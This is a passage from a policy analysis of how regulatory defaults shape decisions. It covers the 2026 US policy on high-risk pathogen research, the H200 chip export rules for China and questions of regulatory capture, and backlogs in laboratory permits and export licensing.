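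The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted a framework for reviewing research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". An HHS panel would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous projects before NIH funded them. No other department set up such a process. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged.

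A project that reached the panel was therefore very likely to win approval. It was harder to predict which projects would be sent to the panel and how long they would wait. Scientists told Undark (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024) that the system was slow, opaque and restrictive, and that policy changes had delayed or discouraged even lower-risk work on influenza and coronaviruses.

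A high approval rate doesn't account for projects that researchers withdrew or never proposed. HHS did not publish how many were withdrawn after NIH referred them to the panel, and nobody can count those never proposed. The department also kept the panel's assessments secret, and the web page that once listed approved projects is no longer active. HHS argued that confidentiality allowed candid criticism of proposals. Publication could also reveal a dangerous method or give a rival laboratory someone else's idea. But with few decisions and no published reasons, researchers could learn almost nothing from earlier cases about how the panel would treat their own.

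### Disagreement about the same project

The best-known dispute concerns a bat coronavirus project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH began funding the project in 2014 through the EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, and reportedly concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered it. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics think both should have, while others reply that the research did not make a virus more transmissible. Both sides were judging the same published results, so much of the dispute was about how to define the research covered.

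The dispute between NIH and its critics is weak evidence about how well committees agree. Many of the critics formed their views after the Covid-19 pandemic had drawn attention to the Wuhan laboratory, and NIH had an interest in defending its decision to fund the work. A proper test would be to give several committees the same files and have each decide without knowing the others' answers.

Some projects also fell outside the definition for reasons unrelated to danger. Boston University officials said the rules did not cover their disputed study because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. One consulting firm estimates that the private sector carries out about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. A privately funded laboratory could easily predict the outcome because it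 did not need this approval.

### A policy replaced the day before it took effect

In May 2024 the Biden administration tried to make the rules clearer. It merged the 2017 framework with older policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning work whose results could also help someone cause harm. The university and the funding agency would oversee research on listed agents that met certain other criteria. The agency's parent department would also have to review research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential.

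The new policy covered more studies than the old one, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) described it as narrower than a proposal from the previous year. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long argued for tighter control, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways", but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

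The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Even a clear rule is little help to someone planning a five-year project if the government may withdraw the rule before the project starts.

The order also called for the government to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign institutions in countries such as China, and to suspend such research at home until a new policy was ready. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for it and told grant holders to check their existing work for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). By 9 May no other federal agency had issued instructions.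 The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time that several experts thought the order's wording was vague and could stop research with little risk and large benefits.

In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. About half were on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised the list, Britschgi reports, because it included bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public but almost no viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a leading opponent of such research, said dozens of projects on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses met the order's definition. He accused NIH's virology staff of having "simply nullified" the order by not reporting these projects.

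Ebright may be right about the virology staff's motives, or the staff may have read a vague definition more narrowly than their colleagues did. Either way, a researcher could not have predicted the list from the definition. Whether a project stopped seems to have depended partly on which NIH official was responsible for it.

The 120-day deadline was 2 September 2025. The White House released the new policy almost 11 months late, on 28 July 2026. The policy is dated 20 July.

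### How the July 2026 policy works

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the earlier framework. It bans some federally funded research outright and subjects some of the rest to case-by-case review.

| Class of research | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven listed outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Banned |
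| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Could potentially lead to one of those outcomes, and could have such consequences | Possible after independent review |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Takes place in such a country, or elsewhere abroad through such an institution or person | Banned |
| Other risky international research | Could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after a risk assessment |

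The seven outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, making vaccines or treatments against it less effective, and recreating an extinct agent.

Before applying for funding, a microbiologist who thinks her planned project may belong to the potential class must say so in writing and complete an initial analysis of risks and benefits with a review committee at her university. If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, including any changes needed to keep the project out of the banned class. The agency sends these to a single independent body that serves the whole government. That body checks that the project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research and then makes a recommendation to the agency.

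The independent body should finish within 90 days "to the extent practicable", but nothing happens if it misses this target. In export licensing, by contrast, a department that misses its 30-day limit loses its chance to object. The 90 days start only when the body receives the full assessment, so they exclude the university's work and the funding agency's deliberations. The microbiologist can predict roughly how long the body's review will take if it keeps to its target, but not when she will have an answer.

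An expedited review should take no more than 30 days. To qualify, the research must respond directly to a declared public health or agricultural emergency, or be critical to national security, and its potential benefits must exceed its risks. Only the head of a research department or agency, or a representative, can request the review, after consulting the White House science office and the president's national security adviser. Someone in government therefore has to weigh the benefits against the risks before requesting the review, and the reviewers then weigh them again.

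The text describes a faster review, not a waiver of the ban. But Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on drafts of the policy until August 2025, told Britschgi that officials had argued over whether parts of the government could bypass the process on national security grounds. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how strictly the government applies the ban to its own urgent projects.

### The ban moves judgement into its definition

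A ban makes decisions more predictable only if applicants can tell what it covers. Suppose there are 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are plainly too dangerous, 940 are plainly harmless and 50 are hard to classify. Under case-by-case review, competent officials refuse the 10, approve the 940 and argue about the 50. Under a ban they do much the same, except that they argue about whether the ban covers each of the 50. The ban still helps with the 10, because nobody wastes time proposing them and no official can approve one under pressure.

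The definition in the 2026 policy leaves much open to dispute. The older rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens, which researchers could look up. The new policy replaces the lists with a "risk-based approach", and its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or materials, even a mould that rots bread. This covers dangerous pathogens that a list might omit, but the second part of the test, "significant negative societal consequences", then has to exclude nearly all ordinary microbiology.

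The policy defines that phrase as an event with a "substantially negative outcome" for something important, such as public health, agriculture or the economy. This definition adds little precision, but the examples are more useful: a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, or lost trade in a farm product. However, the test is only whether research "could" lead to these consequences, and the policy gives no minimum probability.

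Two sensible committees might disagree about the same tuberculosis project. One could conclude that it poses no risk to society as a whole, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The other could point out that tuberculosis already kills many people and that a strain resistant to treatment would be worse.

Researchers must also judge how likely a project is to produce one of the seven outcomes. A "substantial risk" puts it in the banned class, and a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts puts it in the class for review. If the outcome is possible but "highly unlikely," the project falls in neither class. The policy attaches no numbers to these phrases, so an expert who thinks a project has a 10% chance of making a pathogen more transmissible could reasonably call that substantial, which rules out funding, or merely non-trivial, which leaves funding possible.

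The definition also takes benefits into account. The policy's opening paragraph says the most dangerous research should not happen "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition says some research will help to develop vaccines and treatments, and tells readers to weigh this benefit against the possible harm. If this weighing helps decide whether a project belongs to the banned class, officials need a case-by-case review to find out whether the ban applies. The footnote may mean something weaker, such as that benefits matter only in borderline cases, but the text does not make this clear.

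Some uncertainty would remain even with better drafting, because the ban covers research that "achieves" a listed outcome as well as research that seeks one, and scientists can't be sure of their results in advance. A researcher whose project turns out to meet the definition must stop at once and notify the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. That is a sensible safety rule, but it means that approval doesn't guarantee a project can continue.

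The rules on foreign partners should be easier to predict. The government is to draw up a list of countries, institutions and people of concern, publish it "as appropriate" and update it at least once a year. Where the list is public, a researcher can check whether a partner is on it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that purely computational research is exempt unless it involves one of these entities.

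### Attestations, audits and the incentive to over-report

Under the older policies, funding agencies decided which of their own projects needed higher review. NIH could therefore exempt a project it wanted to support, as critics believe it did with the Wuhan research. The 2026 policy makes this harder. The lead researcher must attest in writing whether a project is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, an official at the university must certify the application, and the funding agency must check for anything they missed. Each year, the independent body may then audit a random sample of up to 25% of the attestations in which a researcher stated that a project was neither.

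The 25% is a maximum, so the body could audit far fewer. But a researcher or institution that breaks the rules may immediately lose current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

Suppose the body audits a quarter of negative attestations and disagrees with 4% of those it reads. A researcher who believes her project is safe then has a 1% chance that the body will audit her attestation and disagree with it. If her laboratory receives $1 million a year, the maximum five-year penalty would cost it $5 million, so its expected loss is $50,000. The government may also treat her violation as the university's. If the university receives $100 million a year, its expected loss under the maximum penalty is $5 million, a hundred times the laboratory's.

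The policy allows the five-year penalty for failing to recognise dangerous research as well as for lying about it, though agencies would presumably treat an honest mistake more gently. The safe course for a university is therefore to declare every doubtful project potentially dangerous, even if the researcher disagrees. Projects that an expert panel would quickly clear would then have to wait for review, and some researchers would choose another subject to avoid the wait.

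Universities may also differ in how cautious they are, because each one that does this kind of research must set up its own committee of at least five experts to apply the same definition. The single independent body should make final recommendations more consistent, but it will see only the projects that researchers declare and the negative attestations it audits. The policy allows the White House science office to check a sample of studies for consistency across funding agencies. If the office published its findings, they would be better evidence of disagreement than the disputes so far.

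### Supporters and critics

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, welcomed the policy as the first "explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). He thinks that some research is too risky to pursue whatever its benefits, and that institutions should answer for the research they fund and carry out. The government also presents the policy as more predictable. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, describes it as turning "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard".

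The new U.S. rules set a single standard, which saves universities from reconciling several overlapping documents, but that standard may not be clear. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the ways officials could apply it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". This criticism is telling because Lipsitch favours strict rules and had praised the clarity of the 2024 policy. According to Huxiu, scientists also complain that they cannot easily tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules.

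Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, went further and told Reardon that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on all research related to infectious disease. That motive is hard to establish, and the policy explicitly permits development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures. But vague rules with heavy penalties can discourage harmless research even when that isn't the intent.

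Other critics object to the ban itself. The American Society for Microbiology warned that ending some of the covered research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should instead pay for safer facilities and better training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. It might fill one left by the earlier policies, under which nobody independent of the funding agencies checked which projects they sent for review.

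Bhattacharya and Segal mainly disagree about whether some experiments are worth their risks, and clearer wording would not resolve that. Lipsitch's complaint is easier to address, because the agencies still have to write guidance on how to apply the policy.

### Waiting for the guidance

The policy gives agencies 180 days to produce that guidance in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, uses the shorter period, which ended in mid-November if it ran from the date on the policy. The independent body was due within 90 days, or by mid-October. There was no sign of NIH's guidance by early December 2026.

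The delay most affects the projects that NIH has already suspended. Their reviews can't begin until the agencies have issued their guidance and the independent body is in place. Some of these researchers have been waiting since July 2025 for a decision on the merits of their work. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees and procedures. The law firm Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* advises them to start before the guidance appears, though they may then have to redo some of the work.

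The guidance could make the ban considerably more predictable by giving worked examples of projects that fall inside and outside it. It could also let researchers ask for a ruling before they write a full proposal, much as exporters can ask the Commerce Department how it classifies an item. The pathogen policy commits agencies to addressing questions from universities but sets no deadline for a reply.

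## Who gains influence over the decision: AI chip exports to China

The officials who write the guidance on pathogen research will decide much of what the ban covers, so universities have a reason to try to influence them. Companies that need export licences have the same reason to influence licensing officials, and usually have more money to spend on it. Political scientists call it capture when a regulator's decisions come to favour the companies it regulates, or others with privileged access to it. Neither default is likely to prevent capture, but the choice between them affects who is best placed to capture the regulator.

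### What each default rewards

The economist George Stigler made the best-known argument about capture in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which says that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer protection from new rivals to a cash subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the Board's creation in 1938. The existing airlines already had permission to fly, so they gained whenever the Board refused someone else.

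A presumption of denial can protect incumbents. A company that already holds a licence, or sells a product just outside the controls, has little reason to want the default relaxed for its competitors.

Under case-by-case review, the obvious target for a company's lobbying is whoever decides its licence application. Suppose a licence would bring a profit of $50 million, and a meeting with a senior official would raise the chance of approval by 20 percentage points. The meeting would add $10 million to the company's expected profit, and the company would not have to share that gain with its rivals. Even a fairly small exporter may then find it worth hiring a former official who can arrange such a meeting.

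Under a presumption of denial, a single meeting is less likely to get an application approved, and companies have more to gain from changing the rule. But a new rule helps every seller, so each is tempted to let others pay to lobby for it. Suppose a looser default would be worth $1 billion to the whole industry, and a $50 million campaign has a 20% chance of securing it. A company with 80% of the market would expect to gain $160 million and would pay for the campaign alone, while a company with 10% would expect to gain only $20 million and would not. A presumption of denial should therefore be least vulnerable to lobbying in an industry of many small exporters and most vulnerable where one company dominates, as Nvidia does in AI chips.

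### How to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often diagnose capture merely because an industry gained from a decision. They say anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. They also require evidence that the industry deliberately sought the change and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

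Few accusations meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest among American cases, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. A Justice Department official told Congress in 1975 that the Board's discretion was to blame, and that regulators with broad discretion had generally used it to favour the companies they regulated. This supports the prediction about case-by-case review, but it was one official's summary.

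Carpenter and Moss also call capture weak if the regulation still leaves the public better off than no regulation would, and strong if it doesn't. They call it "corrosive" when an industry captures a regulator to loosen rules, which is in effect what critics of the chip trade with China allege.

### How the default for the H200 changed

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later presumed denial for most applications. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is powerful, though Nvidia has since released better chips.

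The rule that carried out the announcement took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it without inviting public comment, as the export control law allows, so opponents had no formal chance to object beforehand. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if their "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, is under 21,000 and they exchange data with memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's rival chip, the MI325X, both qualify.

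The rule also caps a company's exports of a chip to China at half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that has shipped a million at home can send up to 500,000. The Bureau measures the cap in chips in its introduction and in processing power in the rule itself, which should give the same limit for a single model. The exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

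Stigler would have recognised that the cap helps established sellers, since a newcomer with few American customers can export very little. But the cap also has a plausible security purpose, because the Bureau wants to keep China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States.

Before export, an independent American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The exporter must certify that no military or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely. It must also describe how the buyer protects its premises and screens its own customers, and list any remote users from China and seven other places. The Bureau says it will routinely check relevant parts of these certifications, but much of the information comes from the buyer.

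According to the law firm Covington (2026), the 25% charge is a tariff on importing such chips into the United States, set by a proclamation separate from the export rule. Chips made abroad have to enter the country for testing, so they would presumably incur the tariff on their way to China. Using a tariff may avoid a legal problem, because the export control law forbids any fee for a licence application.

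The new default covers only one route to Chinese buyers.

| Application | Default from 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200-class chip, from the United States to a buyer in China, with the certifications | Case-by-case review |
| The same chip and buyer, without the certifications | Presumption of denial |
| The same chip, sent to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| The same chip, for a Chinese company's data centre outside China | Presumption of denial |
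| A more powerful chip, for a buyer in China | Presumption of denial |

A Chinese company therefore faced a stricter default for a data centre in Singapore than for one in Shanghai.

The Bureau expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. This forecast is a rare official estimate of how many applications a presumption of denial discourages.

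### What the licence records show

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of requests to sell AI chips to China. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The Bureau approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

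Officials approved about 26% of the chips requested. An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein took this as a sign that they had not approved everything "willy nilly". The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, thought they had approved sales with little scrutiny. The percentage can't settle the disagreement, because officials could reject three-quarters of the chips and still approve sales they should have denied. Companies may also have asked for more chips than they expected to get.

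The Bureau approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, together 31% of the total. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review.

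These approvals did not necessarily break the January rule, which excludes military users as the export regulations define them. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, and it added some of the buyers only after the Bureau had approved their licences. Still, a reviewer working case by case is supposed to notice facts that a fixed definition misses, and a company's links to the Chinese military would seem to be among them.

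The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion (the chips ending up with someone else) as "low" in every application. A rating that is the same on every application can't help a reviewer tell the applications apart. Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that the two companies had empty offices and connections to companies under US sanctions. Mast did not say that the Bureau had approved sales to them.

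Nobody has said publicly how many chips arrived. As of 11 May, the records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped". Nvidia says it made limited, legal shipments and has since stopped. It also reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China, so some buyers evidently received chips.

The records cover December 2025 to May 2026. If officials granted any of these licences before 15 January, they did so after the president's announcement but while the presumption of denial was still formally in force.

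Earlier records also show that the Bureau can approve many sales to companies under a strict listing. In 2021 the same committee released figures for two companies on the Entity List, the telecoms company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Bureau approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth about $42 billion for SMIC's. Many of these licences probably covered less advanced items that qualified for case-by-case review, and companies often sell less than their licences allow.

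### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the Bureau decided in 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power supplied this way, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore legally buy American chips and rent them to a company in China.

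The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, narrows this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, about 570 chips at the January limit. Data centres that already supply this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

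A Chinese company that wants its own data centre abroad still faces a presumption of denial. If it rents from a foreign owner, the new control applies, and the Bureau will review the application case by case. This more lenient default is surprising for a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. It exempts companies with American headquarters if the seller files reports. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, much as Stigler's theory would predict, though the government can reasonably argue that American companies are easier to supervise.

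The new rule also covers factories that make advanced chips for designers the US government has not approved. The regulations presume that such a chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise, and the new rule leaves some designers fewer ways to do so. The presumption determines how the chip is classified, and the likelihood of a licence then depends on the default for that class of product and buyer.

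The rule finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and some model weights that the government had never enforced.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security to issue it. Days later, China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) mentioned reports that the Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagreed about chip exports. Good contacts in Commerce help an exporter less if other parts of the government write the rules, so moving that work out of Commerce may have reduced one company's influence and increased someone else's.

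### Why the government changed the default

The January decision fits the prediction about presumptions of denial, because the change came from the president, covered a whole class of chips, and suited the dominant seller. AMD also benefited, as a smaller company would from a larger competitor's campaign.

Nvidia had access to senior officials. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that older American chips should be allowed to compete abroad if the government permits the sales. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump telephoned Huang twice during his brief absence from the job in November. Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang at the hearing of risking national security for profit and asked "why our government let him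 do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

But these contacts took place ten months after the rule, so they suggest a close relationship but don't show what caused the earlier decision. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This does not rule out capture, because a company can capture a regulator through legal lobbying.

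Revenue is a weaker explanation. A 25% charge on $2.4 billion is $600 million, and even if the government collected that every three months, it would add less than 0.1% to federal revenue. The charge also shouldn't change many decisions. In the earlier example, where the harm from misuse was 99 times the benefit of a legitimate sale, increasing the benefit by 25% raises the approval threshold only from 1% to about 1.25%. The charge may have mattered more as a way to defend the policy in public. Because the industry would rather keep the money, a government that sells access for its own revenue has not been captured by the industry.

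The government may also have believed that the sales served American security. On this view, Chinese developers who build their systems around American chips will keep needing American suppliers, while refusing to sell would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Excluding Nvidia's best chips and giving American customers priority both fit this strategy. The volume cap fits less well, because it limits how dependent China can become. A chip also keeps working after its seller cuts off supplies. Renting out access to chips would give the United States more leverage, because a data centre can end a customer's access at any time, but the November rule restricts renting.

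Officials could hold this view sincerely and still have learned it from Nvidia. Carpenter and Moss discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see a problem as the industry does. They would count Nvidia's influence as capture only if the company set out to shape officials' thinking for its own benefit and the public was worse off as a result.

China's policy helps to explain why few chips seem to have arrived. In January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would block H200 imports except in special cases, such as university research. This does not explain why the US approved the sales, although US officials may have seen little risk in approval if they expected China to block most of them. It does weaken the argument that sales would make China dependent on American chips, since that is hard to achieve while the Chinese government restricts purchases.

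### Which evidence would show capture

Capture is plausible but unproved on the public evidence. The policy clearly moved towards what Nvidia wanted, but critics still have to show that it moved away from the public interest and that Nvidia's efforts helped cause the change.

Carpenter suggests on ProMarket, an economics website, that researchers can use a statute's purpose as their measure of the public interest. For chip exports, that purpose would mainly be national security. The most useful documents would then be the advice defence and intelligence officials gave before December 2025 and records of who met Nvidia and when.

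| Possible finding | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Security officials opposed the sales, and their superiors overruled them at Nvidia's urging | Capture |
| Security officials recommended the sales before Nvidia lobbied for them | A sincere strategy |
| Similar applications did better after a company's executives contacted senior officials | Influence over individual licences |
| Reviewers approved a front company because its papers looked genuine | Poor review |
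| Nvidia made a large profit | Nothing about the cause |

The last row is the easiest to mistake for proof. Carpenter (2014) warns in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a decision may match an industry's wishes simply because the public wants the same thing. The total number of approved chips is poor evidence for the same reason.

Researchers could test for influence over individual decisions by comparing licence records for the same chip, in similar quantities, for similar buyers. But Nvidia and AMD are both large companies that can reach senior officials, so researchers would have no applicant without that access for comparison. They would also learn little from the records about who proposed changing the default. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may be able to answer that. The Senate Banking Committee wants him to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does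 not appear voluntarily.

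## Reviewer workload and drifting standards: laboratory permits and licence queues

Officials can also depart from a default without anyone lobbying them. They may have too many files to read properly, or their idea of an acceptable application may shift over the years while the written standard stays the same.

### What a backlog does to each default

In the worked example, a reviewer who caught 80% of harmful applicants and cleared 90% of harmless ones produced a yield of about 0.49B per applicant. Suppose the same reviewer is now tired and catches only 40% of the harmful ones. The yield becomes

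(0.98 × 0.9 × B) − (0.02 × 0.6 × 99B) = 0.882B − 1.188B ≈ −0.31B,

which is worse than refusing everyone. A tired reviewer may also stop raising false alarms, which helps a little. But even if this one cleared every harmless applicant, the yield would still be about −0.21B.

The agency could instead keep its standards and make applicants wait. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications a year and has enough staff to review 500 carefully.

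| Policy | Value in the first year | Files left waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Review 500 carefully and leave the rest | +243B | 500 |
| Review 500 carefully and approve the rest unread | −257B | 0 |
| Hurry through all 1,000 | −306B | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

Letting applications wait is the best of these policies, but it gets worse every year as the queue grows. Someone who applies two years into this policy joins a queue of 1,000 files and waits two years for an answer. By then, many honest buyers will have gone to other suppliers.

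Under a presumption of denial, a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal. The delayed applicant is in some ways worse off than a refused one, because the agency has given no reasons and there is no decision to appeal. A hurried reviewer who finds nothing decisive in a file will refuse it, so most of the extra mistakes caused by rushing are wrongful refusals.

Case-by-case review has no rule for what a hurried reviewer should do with a half-read application. The agency has to review applications less thoroughly or make applicants wait longer, and its choice probably depends on whether its superiors hear more complaints about delays or about mistakes. Under a presumption of approval, the half-read application is approved. Overwork therefore tends to exaggerate whatever strictness or leniency a default already has.

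### Permits for laboratories

The Federal Select Agent Program controls access to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the US government considers most dangerous, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department run it together. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of these agents, and the FBI checks everyone who would handle them. In 2024 the programme denied 18 people access (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

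A registered laboratory needs separate approval for "restricted experiments", which include making a select agent resistant to a drug in a way that could make the disease harder to control. Reviewers judge each proposal on its facts, and the laboratory may not start until they approve it, however long that takes.

Inspectors then check whether laboratories follow the rules. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports. It took 19 business days on average and met its 30-day target for 88% of them (Federal Select Agent Program). It did so despite a lapse in government funding that autumn. A laboratory with several serious or repeated failings has had to fix them within 30 days or agree to a longer corrective plan, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. The programme can also suspend part of a laboratory's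 work immediately.

Prompt reports suggest that the workload is manageable, but they don't show whether inspectors apply the same standard. In an internal review, CDC's Division of Select Agents and Toxins noted that some laboratories had found that inspectors varied in skill and approach. *The Scientist* also reported that GAO had found a lack of independent oversight of the programme, which then supervised 276 high-containment laboratories.

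Great Britain's 2014 contained-use regulations classify work with genetically modified microorganisms by risk. The laboratory assesses the risk itself and notifies the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. If the work is low-risk (class 2) and the premises have not been used for such work before, the laboratory may start 45 days after the regulator acknowledges the notification, unless the regulator objects. Class 3 and class 4 work carries more risk and needs written consent. The regulator should decide within 90 days if the premises are new to that class of work, or within 45 days if they are not, but the laboratory must wait for the decision even if it is late.

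### When the deadline passes

The British rules contain two opposite deemed decisions. If the regulator stays silent, class 2 work may begin and class 3 work may not.

The American rule on private imaging satellites falls between open-ended review and automatic approval. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the Secretary of Commerce has 60 days to decide, unless the Secretary and the applicant agree to extend the review. If the deadline passes without a decision, the applicant must ask for the licence, and the Secretary must then grant it within three days unless there is specific, credible evidence that the applicant will break the rules.

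| Permission | Time limit | If the reviewer has not answered |
|---|---|---|
| US satellite imaging licence | 60 days | The applicant can ask for the licence, and only specific evidence can stop it |
| British class 2 work, first time on the premises | 45 days | Work may start |
| British class 3 or 4 work | 45 or 90 days | Work may not start |
| US restricted experiment | None | Work may not start |
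| US export licence | 90 days | The application stays pending |

Whether an agency's silence should count as approval depends on who is applying. In the worked example, each unread approval loses about 1.00B on average. Once about a third of applications went through unread, the total would turn negative even if the agency reviewed the rest carefully. In the safe class from the earlier discussion of sorting, where only 0.1% of applicants are harmful, an unread approval is worth 0.90B and a reviewed one 0.88B. Deemed approval loses nothing there and spares the applicant the wait. The British rules follow this pattern, although a laboratory that wants to start quickly has a reason to rate its work as class 2.

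Deadlines can also change decisions. If no reply counts as approval, an official short of time has a reason to refuse a doubtful application or to ask the applicant a question that pauses the deadline. The satellite rule makes refusal difficult by requiring evidence for it. Where no reply counts as refusal, the official faces less pressure and can put off the hardest applications.

### The export licence queue

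The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53%, according to GAO. Its licensing arm had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, so applications per post rose from about 114 to 174. The Bureau had not made a long-term staffing plan for the whole organisation since 2016.

It has since lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, Tom's Hardware reports. The number of applications it processed also fell by about a fifth between 2023 and 2025, to roughly 30,500. If the number of licensing posts shrank in proportion, each remaining post handled about 175 applications, almost the same as before, and the departures alone would roughly account for the fall in output.

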